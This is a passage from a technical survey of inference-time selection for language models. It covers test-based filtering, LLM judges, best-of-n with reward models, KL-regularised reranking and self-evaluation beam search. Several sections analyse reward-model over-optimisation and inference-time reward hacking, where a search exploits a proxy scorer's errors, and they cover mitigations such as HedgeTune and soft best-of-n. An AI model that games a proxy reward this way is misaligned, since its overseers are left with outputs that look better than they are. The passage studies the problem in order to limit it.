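| Ten tests, then reward model | 18.1 | 66 | 90.1 | 86.6 |
| All tests | 20.7 | 3 | 96.0 | 90.0 |

On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, staged verification was about 22 times as fast as the full test suite and 2.6 points less accurate. Most of the benefit came from the tests. Once ten tests had filtered the candidates, the reward model beat a simple majority vote by only 0.9 points on CodeContests and 0.5 on MBPP, and it did worse than the vote on HumanEval.

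The filter helps the reward model by removing wrong programs that the model scores too highly. Programs with syntax errors ranked near the bottom, averaging position 97 out of 128, so removing them changed little. Programs that failed tests averaged position 65. Many of the overrated programs contained small slips, such as using the Python operator / (ordinary division) where // (division rounded down to a whole number) was needed. Running a single test can reveal such an error even though the two versions look almost the same.

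### Hiding test results from the judge

Developers often have no tests, so a language model has to write them. Yang and colleagues studied this case for Verilog, with ten candidates from each of nine generators. One part of their system writes tests from the specification without seeing the candidates. Another part, a small language model trained as a judge, reads the specification and a candidate and votes three times on whether the candidate is correct. The combined score is

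0.6 × (share of tests passed) + 0.4 × (share of votes in favour)

The system groups candidates that pass and fail the same tests, and scores each group by the highest vote share among its members, without using the generator's likelihood. Like LEVER's sum over programs with equal results, grouping makes the score depend less on how a program is written. This was needed because the judge sometimes gave different scores to identical copies of the same code.

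Yang and colleagues also tried giving the judge the test results, much as LEVER's verifier receives the result of each program. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two benchmarks.

| Method | VerilogEval-v2 | ResBench |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 54.0 | 53.2 |
| Judge alone | 62.8 | 63.1 |
| Judge that sees the test results | 60.6 | 63.7 |
| Judge and tests scored separately, then combined | 65.1 | 68.3 |
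| Oracle | 71.3 | 77.8 |

Combining the two scores at the end worked better for all nine generators on both benchmarks. On VerilogEval-v2, the judge did worse with the test results than without them. Its written reasoning showed that it tended to defer to the tests. It approved programs with errors the tests had missed and rejected correct programs when the tests were faulty.

These findings are consistent with LEVER's. Yang and colleagues trained their judge without test results, then changed only its prompt. LEVER's verifier was trained on execution results, so it could learn how much to rely on them. A judge trained to allow for unreliable tests might also do better, but the Verilog study did not test one.

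The weight of 0.6 came from a sweep in which values between 0.3 and 0.6 did best. The sweep appears to have used the same benchmarks as the final results, so those results may be slightly too high, although performance changed little over that range.

### What tests can and cannot certify

A program that fails a correct test is wrong, so Orlanski and colleagues could safely discard every program that failed one of the benchmark's own tests. With generated tests, the same rule would discard many correct programs. In the Verilog study, generated tests rejected 47% of correct programs on one benchmark and 50% on the other, while accepting 13% and 7% of incorrect ones. A weighted score can keep a correct program that fails a faulty test if the judge rates the program highly.

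Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because it shows only that the program works on the inputs tried. Orlanski and colleagues ran randomly chosen tests on programs written for the hard problems in CodeContests. They report false-positive rates of 86% for one test and 60% for ten with a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, and 80% and 51% with a 3-billion-parameter one. These rates apparently give the share of passing programs that were wrong, since a ten-test filter removed at least 90% of all candidates. The full test suite has no false positives only because the benchmark counts any program that passes every test as correct.

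In SQL, counting names skips rows where the name is missing, while counting rows includes them. The two queries in the student example both return 5 for this class but could differ for another. LEVER similarly treats them as equivalent because it compares only their results. In its training data, a program that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning is also labeled correct.

Compiling is weaker evidence that a program is correct than passing a test, but a compiler can check code before the program is complete. In *Verifiers in the Loop*, Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) used compilers and type checkers during generation to help translate programs from one language to another. Their system pauses at the end of a statement, block or function, closes any open brackets, and runs the checks. If a check fails, the system deletes the latest piece of code and tries again with the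 error message in the prompt. An error sometimes appears well after its cause, so if the same message keeps appearing, the system deletes a larger piece.

Compared with checking only complete programs and retrying, this raised the share of C-to-Rust translations that compiled from 72.3% to 82.0% with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The share of JavaScript-to-TypeScript translations that passed the checks rose from 33.3% to 46.0%. A Rust program can compile and still behave differently from the C original, so Zhou and colleagues also ran both versions on the same inputs. They had no such tests for TypeScript.

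A system can also over-optimise for the tests. Suppose that one sampled program in 1,000 is correct, and that a wrong program has a 1% chance of passing the available tests. Among the programs that pass, wrong ones then outnumber correct ones by about ten to one. Suppose also that the system picks at random among the programs that pass. Increasing the number of samples from ten to 1,000 then raises its chance of finding a passing program from about 10% to nearly 100%, but its chance of choosing a correct one rises only from about 1% to about 9%.

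## Choosing the best of n answers with a reward model

Most requests to a chatbot have no tests to run and no single right answer, so developers score the answers with a reward model trained on human choices. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability:

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x,y₂) − r(x,y₁)))

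If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. If one answer's reward is higher by 2, its probability is 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices, and the reward r(x,y) then serves as the external score.

Best-of-n ranks the sampled answers by this reward alone, so nothing in the ranking counts against a strange answer that the reward model overrates.

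### The highest score also has a large error

The earlier model of errors in translation metrics also applies here. Each reward is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of n draws from such a distribution averages 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. Because rewards add two independent variables, their standard deviation is √2, and the highest of n rewards averages √2 times these values.

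Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove how much of a reward is real in this case. With both averages at zero,

expected quality = reward × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

With equal variances, half of the top reward is quality and half is error.

| n | Top reward | True quality of that answer | Its error | Best quality in the pool |
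|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

A noisier reward model picks worse answers. If the error's standard deviation is 2, only a fifth of the top reward comes from quality on average, and the answer chosen from 1,000 has an expected quality of 1.45. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

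True quality still rises with n, so normal, independent errors can't explain why quality sometimes falls.

### Errors that make quality fall

The quality of the chosen answer can fall as the pool grows only if the reward model's errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution, meaning that very large errors are more common, or become systematic at high rewards. Suppose that a glitch in the reward model adds 10 points to one answer in 1,000, regardless of quality. If a pool contains a glitched answer, one will almost always be chosen, because the best ordinary reward in a pool of 1,000 averages only 4.58. The chance that a pool contains a glitched answer is about 1% with ten answers, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000.

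The expected quality is 1.08 for n = 10, 1.61 for n = 100 and 0.97 for n = 1,000. It rises slightly to 1.06 for n = 10,000, because the pool then contains about ten glitched answers and the reward model can pick a fairly good one among them.

Systematic errors arise when a pattern in the training data stops holding. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. Length is a useful clue among ordinary answers, but a search for the highest reward finds unusually long ones, which the reward model still scores higher for extra length that no longer helps.

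### A verifier that did worse after 400 samples

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues reported an early case of such a fall in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 to generate solutions to the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. For each training problem, they sampled 100 solutions and labelled a solution correct if it reached the right final answer. They then trained a verifier to predict these labels, for use in best-of-n.

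With a generator and verifier of 6 billion parameters each, accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to 400, then declined. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search eventually finds incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which suggests to them that the verifier relied on fairly coarse clues.

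In one example, Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. The 6-billion-parameter verifier chose an incorrect solution that gave Brad 100 dollars and Jeff 400. The multiplication is correct and the solution reads smoothly, but the shares add up to 500 dollars instead of 100.

Taking a majority vote among the top-ranked solutions reduces the influence of any one that the verifier overrated. Cobbe and colleagues got the best results by using the top three to five of 100 samples, or roughly the top 30 of 3,200. Verifiers are still useful despite such errors. With 100 samples per problem, the 6-billion-parameter system with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter generator that gave a single answer.

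### How far best-of-n moves from the generator

The number of samples measures the strength of a search only for best-of-n. A more general measure is how far the distribution of returned answers, q, has moved from the generator's distribution, p. Researchers usually measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y|x) log [q(y|x) / p(y|x)]

The sum covers all possible answers. The divergence is zero when q and p are the same, and it grows as q concentrates on answers that the generator rarely gives. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

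For best-of-n, the divergence can be worked out from n alone. Rank all possible answers by reward, and let u be the percentile of the returned answer, from 0 to 1. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The best of n samples has the density n uⁿ⁻¹, under which log u averages −1/n. Therefore

KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.40 nats for n = 10, 3.62 for n = 100 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Doubling n never adds more than about 0.69 nats, so the best-of-n distribution diverges slowly from the generator's as n grows.

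The formula is exact if two samples never tie. Otherwise it is an upper bound. Each answer then covers a range of percentiles, so recording only the answer discards information about the percentile u, and discarding information cannot increase the divergence. In the extreme case, a generator that always writes the same answer has a divergence of zero for any n.

### Gao's experiment with a stand-in for human raters

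Measuring in detail how quality rises and falls would take an enormous number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and used 90% of the pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers with a proxy and scored those answers with the gold model.

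The proxy score kept rising with n, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score for best-of-n follows the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where the team fitted α and β separately for each proxy. The first term is the gain from better selection, and the second is the growing loss from over-optimisation. The peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the score peaks at 0.83 with about 43 samples and falls to 0.66 with 1,000.

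Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold scores well when they tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a close fit to the data used to choose it. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so over-optimisation lowered their gold scores less. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance.

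A larger generator did not over-optimise sooner. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence with generators of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, although the larger generator started with a higher score and gained less. Reinforcement learning, which changes the generator's weights to raise the reward, needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor basis for comparing different methods.

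Results for individual questions are more irregular than these averages. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). With 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes (0.90 and −0.34), and with 30,000, it was one about potholes (0.95 and 0.55). The gold model therefore gave the pothole answer a higher score than "A sponge", the usual answer to the riddle. The experiment measures disagreement between the two reward models and does not account for errors in the gold model itself.

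### How much preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a system moves K nats from the generator and learns from M comparisons, its average gain in true quality is at most

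σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2aM)})

where a is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The first limit is that moving K nats can't raise the average of a normal distribution by more than σ√(2K), even with perfect knowledge of quality. For 1,000 samples, K is 5.91 and this limit is 3.44σ, close to the 3.24σ that best-of-n achieves with a perfect scorer. The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2aM are relevant to the prompt, and the comparisons provide no information about the quality of any other response. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected quality of the best response among those 2aM or so.

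Because the square root of a logarithm grows very slowly, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the second limit only by a factor of about 1.4 if every response is relevant. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the divergence grow with log M. The divergence of best-of-n is roughly log n − 1, so under this recommendation n should grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

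They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The bound levels off and does not describe the fall that Gao and colleagues observed, so it limits how much a reward model could achieve but does not predict how badly a poor one could do.

### Likelihood as a brake

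Developers can also limit over-optimisation by charging for divergence. Instead of maximising the expected reward alone, they choose the distribution q that maximises

Σ q(y|x) r(x,y) − β KL(q‖p)

Here β is the price of each nat, unrelated to the β in Gao's curve. To find the solution, define

q\*(y|x) = p(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective gives

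β log Z(x) − β KL(q‖q\*)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive and is zero only when q = q\*, so q\* is the best distribution.

The logarithm of q\* is log p(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x). Since log Z(x) is the same for all answers to a prompt, the most probable answer under q\* is the one that maximises

log p(y|x) + r(x,y)/β

This is the general reranking rule with λ = 1/β. An answer whose log p is 4 lower than another's must have a reward more than 4β higher to beat it. That is more than 2 points at β = 0.5 and more than 0.4 at β = 0.1. A larger weight on the reward therefore means a weaker penalty on answers that are unlikely under the generator.

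The log p term limits over-optimisation only if the answers the reward model overrates are also improbable under the generator. If the generator often writes long, flattering answers and the reward model overrates them, log p won't prevent them from being chosen. Khalaf and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can still over-optimise when the reward's errors have heavy tails.

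In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty limited divergence but did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, although the team warns that this may depend on the training settings.

### Why sampled pools need different treatment

Maximizing log p + r/β gives the most probable answer under q\*, which can be very different from an answer sampled from q\*.

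Suppose a generator gives one stock reply with probability 0.01 and each of 990 detailed replies with probability 0.001. The stock reply has a reward of 0, each detailed reply has a reward of 2, and β = 1. The rule chooses the stock reply, because its combined score is log 0.01 + 0 = −4.61 and the combined score of each detailed reply is log 0.001 + 2 = −4.91.

A draw from q\* would almost never return the stock reply. Each detailed reply has a weight of 0.001 × e² ≈ 0.0074, and together they have a weight of 7.3, compared with 0.01 for the stock reply. The stock reply's probability under q\* is therefore about 0.14%. It scores highest only because the good answers are divided among many wordings. The same problem makes empty translations the most probable outputs of some generators.

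A sampled pool already reflects p, so to draw approximately from q\*, a system should choose among the samples with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β) alone. Khalaf and colleagues call this *soft best-of-n*. Including p again would count it twice and approximate a distribution proportional to p² exp(r/β). As β approaches zero, soft best-of-n becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as β grows, it approaches a random choice from the pool.

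*Regularised best-of-n* adds a penalty to the reward before choosing the maximum. One form returns the sampled answer with the highest r + β log p. This is clearly justified if the system must always give the same answer y, because its KL divergence is then −log p(y|x) and the objective above becomes exactly r + β log p. But a system that draws a new pool each time can give different answers, and its KL divergence is already at most log n − (n − 1)/n.

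In the example, a pool of 100 contains the stock reply about 63% of the time, and this form of regularised best-of-n returns that reply whenever it is in the pool. Ordinary best-of-n would return a detailed reply. The penalty helps only when the improbable answers are the ones the reward model overrates. These results do not carry over directly to a beam search pool, because its candidates do not appear in proportion to p.

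### Two small models as a reward model

The formula for q\* also works in reverse. If developers have an untuned model p and a version q\* tuned to maximise some reward, they can recover that reward:

r(x,y) = β log [q\*(y|x) / p(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for all answers to a prompt, so the log-probability difference between the two models ranks them in the same order as the reward. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues) uses this difference from a pair of small models to guide a much larger generator. The difference is a sum over tokens, so it can also score an unfinished answer, whereas most reward models are designed for complete ones.

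The search keeps W partial answers and works on chunks of L tokens:

1. For each partial answer, sample K continuations of L tokens from the large generator.
2. Score each of the W × K results by its log-probability under the small tuned model minus its log-probability under the small untuned one.
3. Keep the W results with the highest scores.
4. Repeat until all the answers are complete, then return the one with the highest score.

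This method is best-of-n when W = 1 and each chunk is a whole answer. It is ordinary beam search on the difference when each chunk is one token and every possible token is considered as a continuation.

The score leaves out the large generator's log p. Instead, the search samples only K continuations from the generator, which makes improbable ones unlikely to appear. The search can therefore use a commercial model whose probabilities are hidden, and the small models can have a different vocabulary. However, sampling constrains the output only implicitly, and Zhou and colleagues warn that larger values of W × K or shorter chunks can move the output too far from the generator and cause over-optimisation.

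The method was tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with one of its own, and the benchmark corrected the results for answer length. The guide was Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, paired with its untuned version. Zephyr's own win rate was only about 10%.

| Large generator | Win rate alone | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.1% | 13.7% |
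| Llama 2 70B | 16.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.9% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.4% | 37.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0% | 20.1% |

A weak model can apparently help a stronger one, because recognising a preferred style takes less ability than writing the answer. Using the same score for ordinary best-of-n gave little or no improvement over the strong generators. However, a language model judged these results, and the study did not check its judgements with people.

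A smaller summarisation experiment used GPT-2 XL to generate summaries in chunks of five tokens and a gold reward model to score them. When the search kept one partial summary, increasing the number of continuations per partial summary (K) from 1 to 4 raised the gold score from −0.87 to 0.15, but increasing K to 16 lowered it to −0.20. Keeping eight partial summaries with two continuations each, also 16 continuations per step, gave 1.01. The team suggests that keeping several partial summaries avoids dead ends. Over-optimisation could also explain the drop at K = 16, because choosing the best of 16 at every chunk selects much more strongly for a high score than choosing the best of two.

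### Setting n with HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues offer a way to find when more search stops helping. They begin with a theorem that, as n grows, the expected true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. It can therefore rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. The theorem covers any true reward that is bounded and never negative.

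As stated in the 2025 paper, the claim is too broad. Suppose that the true reward is 1 for answers between the 90th and 99th percentiles of the proxy score and for those above the 99.9th, and 0 for all others. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then

0.99ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is 0.09 for n = 1, 0.72 for n = 20, 0.32 for n = 200 and 0.63 for n = 1,000. It turns twice. The earlier example with a glitch behaves in a similar way. For best-of-n, a single peak does follow if true quality itself rises and then falls only once across the proxy percentiles, which may be a reasonable assumption for many reward models.

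Their second contribution, *Best-of-Poisson*, generates one answer plus a random number of others, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and returns the answer with the highest proxy score. If the proxy scores are converted to percentiles, the resulting distribution is very close to q\*. Its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher at the same expected score. Developers can therefore imitate a range of tuned models by changing μ, without training them. But q\* is the best distribution for the proxy score, so Best-of-Poisson can over-optimise too.

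*HedgeTune* is the procedure for choosing n, μ or the temperature of soft best-of-n. For best-of-n it works as follows:

1. Collect a set of answers with both proxy and true scores.
2. Convert each proxy score to a percentile u, and estimate the true reward t(u) at each percentile.
3. Find the n at which a small increase no longer changes the expected true reward:

∫ t(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

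4. Round n to a whole number.

The expression in step 3 is the derivative of the expected true reward with respect to n. Raising n makes percentiles above e^(−1/n) more likely and those below it less likely. At n = 100, this threshold is at about the 99th percentile. More samples therefore help only if the answers above the threshold are better than the ones they replace. If the reward has several turning points, the equation has several solutions, and some of them are local minima.

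The main requirement is true scores, which may come from an expensive reward model or a language-model judge. Most of these scores need to be for answers near the top of the proxy ranking. At n = 1,000, the dividing line is at about the 99.9th percentile, so a random sample of 10,000 answers has only about ten above it. Khalaf and colleagues had gold scores for 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, far more than people could rate. They add that without true scores, developers can still look for a good setting by trial and error on preference data.

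In their first test, a 1.4-billion-parameter model generated 60,000 responses to one prompt. The team made the proxy score equal to the true score except at the top of the ranking, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true score. When this reversal covered only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n at its best temperature had an expected true reward about 10% higher than that of best-of-n, starting at about 50 samples.

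The second test followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with proxies of 44 million parameters trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In some runs, the team made 25% of the labels wrong. Where over-optimisation appeared, tuning n or μ found the peak, and soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature stayed at the peak value as n increased. When the proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, the best setting made no use of the proxy.

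Khalaf and colleagues credit Huang and colleagues (2025) with an earlier proof that best-of-n suffers from over-optimisation when n is large, whereas the theorem behind HedgeTune is meant to describe the whole curve. Huang and colleagues used a form of rejection sampling as a remedy, and others have tried regularisation or several reward models at once. Khalaf and colleagues object that these remedies require extra samples or estimates of quantities such as the KL divergence, but HedgeTune itself requires true scores.

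### Using the reward model only to decide what to check

A reliable but resource-intensive verifier can make the final choice instead of the reward model. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026), the reward model ranks the candidates, and the verifier checks those near the top until one passes. If the reward model ranks a bad candidate too high, the verifier rejects it, so the error only wastes a check.

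If the system knew how likely a candidate with each reward was to pass, it would use the least effort by checking only candidates whose chance exceeds a threshold. Suppose generating and scoring a candidate takes 1 unit of effort and checking it takes 10. One candidate in ten gets a high reward and has a 50% chance of passing, while the rest have a 1% chance. Finding a high-reward candidate takes 10 units on average, and checking it takes another 10. Half of these candidates pass, so finding a correct answer takes 40 units on average, compared with about 186 if the system checked every candidate.

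In practice these chances are unknown and vary between prompts, so Dughmi and colleagues start with a small pool and roughly double the budget each round, generating more candidates and checking the highest-ranked ones that remain. They prove that the expected cost is at most 154 times the lowest possible, provided that a higher reward never means a lower chance of passing. Over-optimisation violates this condition, but they found that the condition held reasonably well on their mathematics and programming benchmarks.

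The measured savings are more encouraging than the factor of 154. On prompts with at least one correct candidate, the adaptive method found a correct answer every time. To match that, a policy with a fixed pool size and number of checks needed at least 2.9 times the adaptive method's average budget on competition mathematics and 5.5 times on competitive programming. With the same average budget, the best fixed policy succeeded in only 74.4% of mathematics trials and 88% of programming trials.

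## Beam search with self-evaluation of reasoning steps

A model usually solves a mathematics problem in several steps, and one wrong step can spoil everything after it. Scoring the finished solution comes too late to steer the model away from the mistake, and training a verifier requires labelled solutions. To avoid both problems, *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning* (Xie, Kawaguchi et al., 2023) prompts the same model a second time to evaluate whether each new step is correct, and uses the answers to guide a beam search.

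### A step as the unit of search

This search extends a partial candidate by a whole reasoning step at a time instead of a token. In most of the mathematics experiments, a step is a line of Python, and running the finished program gives the answer. This method is called program-aided language modelling (PAL). In the commonsense experiments, a step is a sentence of written reasoning. A sequence of steps is called a *chain*.

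The second prompt, used after each step, contains the question, the chain so far, and a request to judge whether the latest step is (A) correct or (B) incorrect. The score C is the probability the model assigns to "A". The prompt also contains a few worked examples. In one, CDs cost 7 dollars each and shipping adds 4 dollars to the whole order, so a step that prices each CD at 7 + 4 = 11 dollars is marked incorrect.

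Some examples label a final step correct when its only error is a wrong number carried over from an earlier step. The earlier step's low score therefore has to keep lowering the chain's overall score, and the objective ensures this by multiplying the scores of all the steps.

### The objective and its weight

For a chain with steps s₁ to s_T, the objective is

E = ∏ₜ P(sₜ)^l × C(sₜ)^(1−l)

where P(sₜ) is the generator's probability for step t and l is between 0 and 1. Taking the logarithm and dividing by l, as with the interpolation described earlier, gives

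log p(y|x) + ((1 − l)/l) Σₜ log C(sₜ)

This is the general rule, with the sum of log C as the external score and λ = (1 − l)/l. Xie and colleagues used l = 0.5 for every dataset, so λ = 1 and the two terms have equal weight. (Their analysis of the results attaches the symbol to C instead of P, which makes no difference at 0.5.)

Developers still use searches of this kind. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives almost the same formula but replaces the sum over steps with a single estimate of the whole partial chain's value. The beam search in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) leaves out the likelihood and keeps the partial answers that a prompted judge scores highest.

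### Choosing which chains to keep

Ordinary beam search always keeps the k best candidates. Xie and colleagues used *stochastic beam search*, which can also keep a lower-scoring one:

1. For each of the k chains, sample n possible next steps from the generator.
2. Score each step with the second prompt and update E for the extended chain.
3. Draw k of the nk extended chains without replacement, with probabilities proportional to exp(E/τ).
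4. Multiply the temperature τ by a decay factor α, and repeat until the chains are complete.

The table shows how τ affects the first draw from three invented chains.

| E | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 | τ close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 46% | 73% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 37% | 27% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 17% | 0.5% | 0% |

Because E is a product of numbers below 1, it shrinks as the chain grows, and so do the differences between chains. If two chains have E values of 0.06 and 0.05, a τ of 0.5 gives them nearly equal chances of being sampled. Xie and colleagues set α to 0.5, which halves τ after every step and keeps the later draws from becoming almost random.

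With Codex as the generator, they kept five chains and sampled 16 continuations of each, for 80 candidates per step and up to 1,280 over the maximum of 16 steps. To return a single chain, they set τ to 0, which gives ordinary beam search. For a majority vote over many chains, they set τ to 0.5 with Python programs, because a vote benefits from variety.

### Accuracy and cost on school mathematics

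The table gives the results on GSM8K with Codex writing Python. The token counts include the model's input when it evaluates steps.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 72.0% | 300 |
| Search, one chain | 80.2% | 27,700 |
| Majority vote over sampled programs | 80.4% | 7,400 |
| Search, then majority vote | 85.5% | 550,000 |

The search improved on a single program by 8.2 percentage points but used about 90 times as many tokens. A plain majority vote did just as well with about a quarter of the search's tokens. Combining the search with a vote gave the best result, 85.5% compared with 80.4% for the plain vote, but used about 74 times as many tokens as the plain vote. The abstract reports this 5.1-point difference as a gain of 6.34%, which is a relative figure.

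A fairer comparison used Llama 2 13B, with only two continuations per chain so that the search took about as much compute as the plain majority vote. Each method ended with a majority vote.

| Dataset | Plain vote | Search, then vote |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.8 | 46.1 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| SVAMP (reworded arithmetic) | 71.2 | 74.6 |
| ASDiv (varied arithmetic) | 66.2 | 67.7 |
| TabMWP (problems with tables) | 43.7 | 49.6 |
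| StrategyQA (commonsense) | 71.0 | 70.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.4 | 74.0 |

The search used fewer tokens than the plain vote on GSM8K (12,600 versus 13,900). This comparison is the best evidence for the method, because extra computation can't explain the gains on the five mathematics datasets.

The search did not beat the plain vote on either commonsense dataset. Xie and colleagues blame the shorter chains, which give the search fewer chances to stop an error from spreading. The scores were also less informative. With Codex, they clearly separated correct from incorrect chains on arithmetic but barely did so on commonsense questions. For the StrategyQA question of whether the Norse goddess Freya is a combination of Athena and Aphrodite, the expected answer was yes, because Freya is associated with both war and love. A chain that answered no, on the grounds that Freya is Norse and the other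 two are Greek, still got high correctness scores.

Accuracy improved more on longer chains. On GSM8K, it rose by 5.5 points on the problems with the fewest steps and 9.8 points on those with the most, but the longer problems also had more errors to correct. The search removed 39% of the errors on the shortest problems, 31% on the middle group and 36% on the longest, so chain length made little difference in relative terms. Chain length mattered on StrategyQA, where the search removed about 2% of the errors on the shorter chains and 11% on the longest.

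### What self-evaluation adds to the search

Xie and colleagues also ran the GSM8K search with each score on its own. Accuracy was 77.1% with the generator's probability alone, 74.5% with self-evaluation alone and 80.2% with both. Searching over steps by likelihood therefore accounts for 5.1 of the 8.2 points gained over a single program. Adding self-evaluation accounts for the other 3.1, or about 41 of the 1,319 problems.

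The result for self-evaluation alone is surprising, because C separated correct chains from incorrect ones better than P did when Codex wrote the chains without a search. But the search picks the highest C out of 80 candidates at every step, so over-optimisation could explain the drop. The generator's probability seems to limit over-optimisation, even though the search has already used that probability to sample the steps.

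These three accuracy figures are the only ones the paper reports for different weights. Its appendix varies the weight more finely, but reports AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct chain scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. AUC changed little over the range of weights. It was also measured on chains generated without a search, so it can't show which weight would work best during a search.

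A later test found no benefit from searching by the generator's probability alone. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, ranked partial chains by perplexity, which depends on the average log-probability per token. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. With this ranking, widening the beam from one to four left Qwen's accuracy unchanged and lowered Llama's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9, while a trained step scorer improved all three. Codex was writing Python for school mathematics, where its probabilities may have been more useful for ranking partial solutions.

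Dalal and colleagues explain the declines with a model in which one candidate is correct, its quality exceeds that of the others by Δ, and every score has random noise of standard deviation σ. They predict that search stops helping when the number of candidates exceeds

1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

For a pool of 80, as in the Codex experiments, Δ would have to be about three times σ. However, the formula only gives the pool size at which the best wrong candidate is expected to outscore the correct one. Under the same assumptions, the highest-scoring candidate is still more likely to be correct than one picked at random, whatever the pool size. As with reward models, this kind of random noise can't explain why accuracy fell below that of a single sample.

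### Whether a model can be its own external scorer

Self-evaluation fits the definition of an external scorer used here because C is a different number from the probability of the step. But the same weights produce both numbers, so if the model misinterprets a problem, it may generate a wrong step and then give that step a high C for the same reason.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied this with 37 models and nine benchmarks. One model, the solver, answers repeatedly until another, the verifier, accepts an answer. The *verifier gain* is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's ordinary accuracy. Suppose that the solver is right 60% of the time and that the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers. If it also accepts 40% of wrong ones, the accuracy of accepted answers is

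0.54 / (0.54 + 0.16) ≈ 77%

which is a gain of 17 points. If it accepts 80% of wrong answers, the accuracy is only 63% and the gain is 3 points.

Models gained least from verification when they checked their own answers, slightly more when the verifier was another model from the same family, and most when it came from a different family. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. The gain also shrank as the solver's and verifier's answers became more alike, as expected if they make the same errors.

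Shared errors may not be the whole explanation. When a strong model checks solutions from other model families, the solvers are often weaker, so there is more room for improvement and the mistakes may be more obvious. Lu and colleagues also found signs of self-checking, such as "let me check", in 96% of Qwen3's ordinary solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second check adds little if the model already checked its work while solving the problem.

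Self-evaluation can still be useful. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) reports that models typically did better when choosing among several answers than when answering directly, including when the answers were their own.

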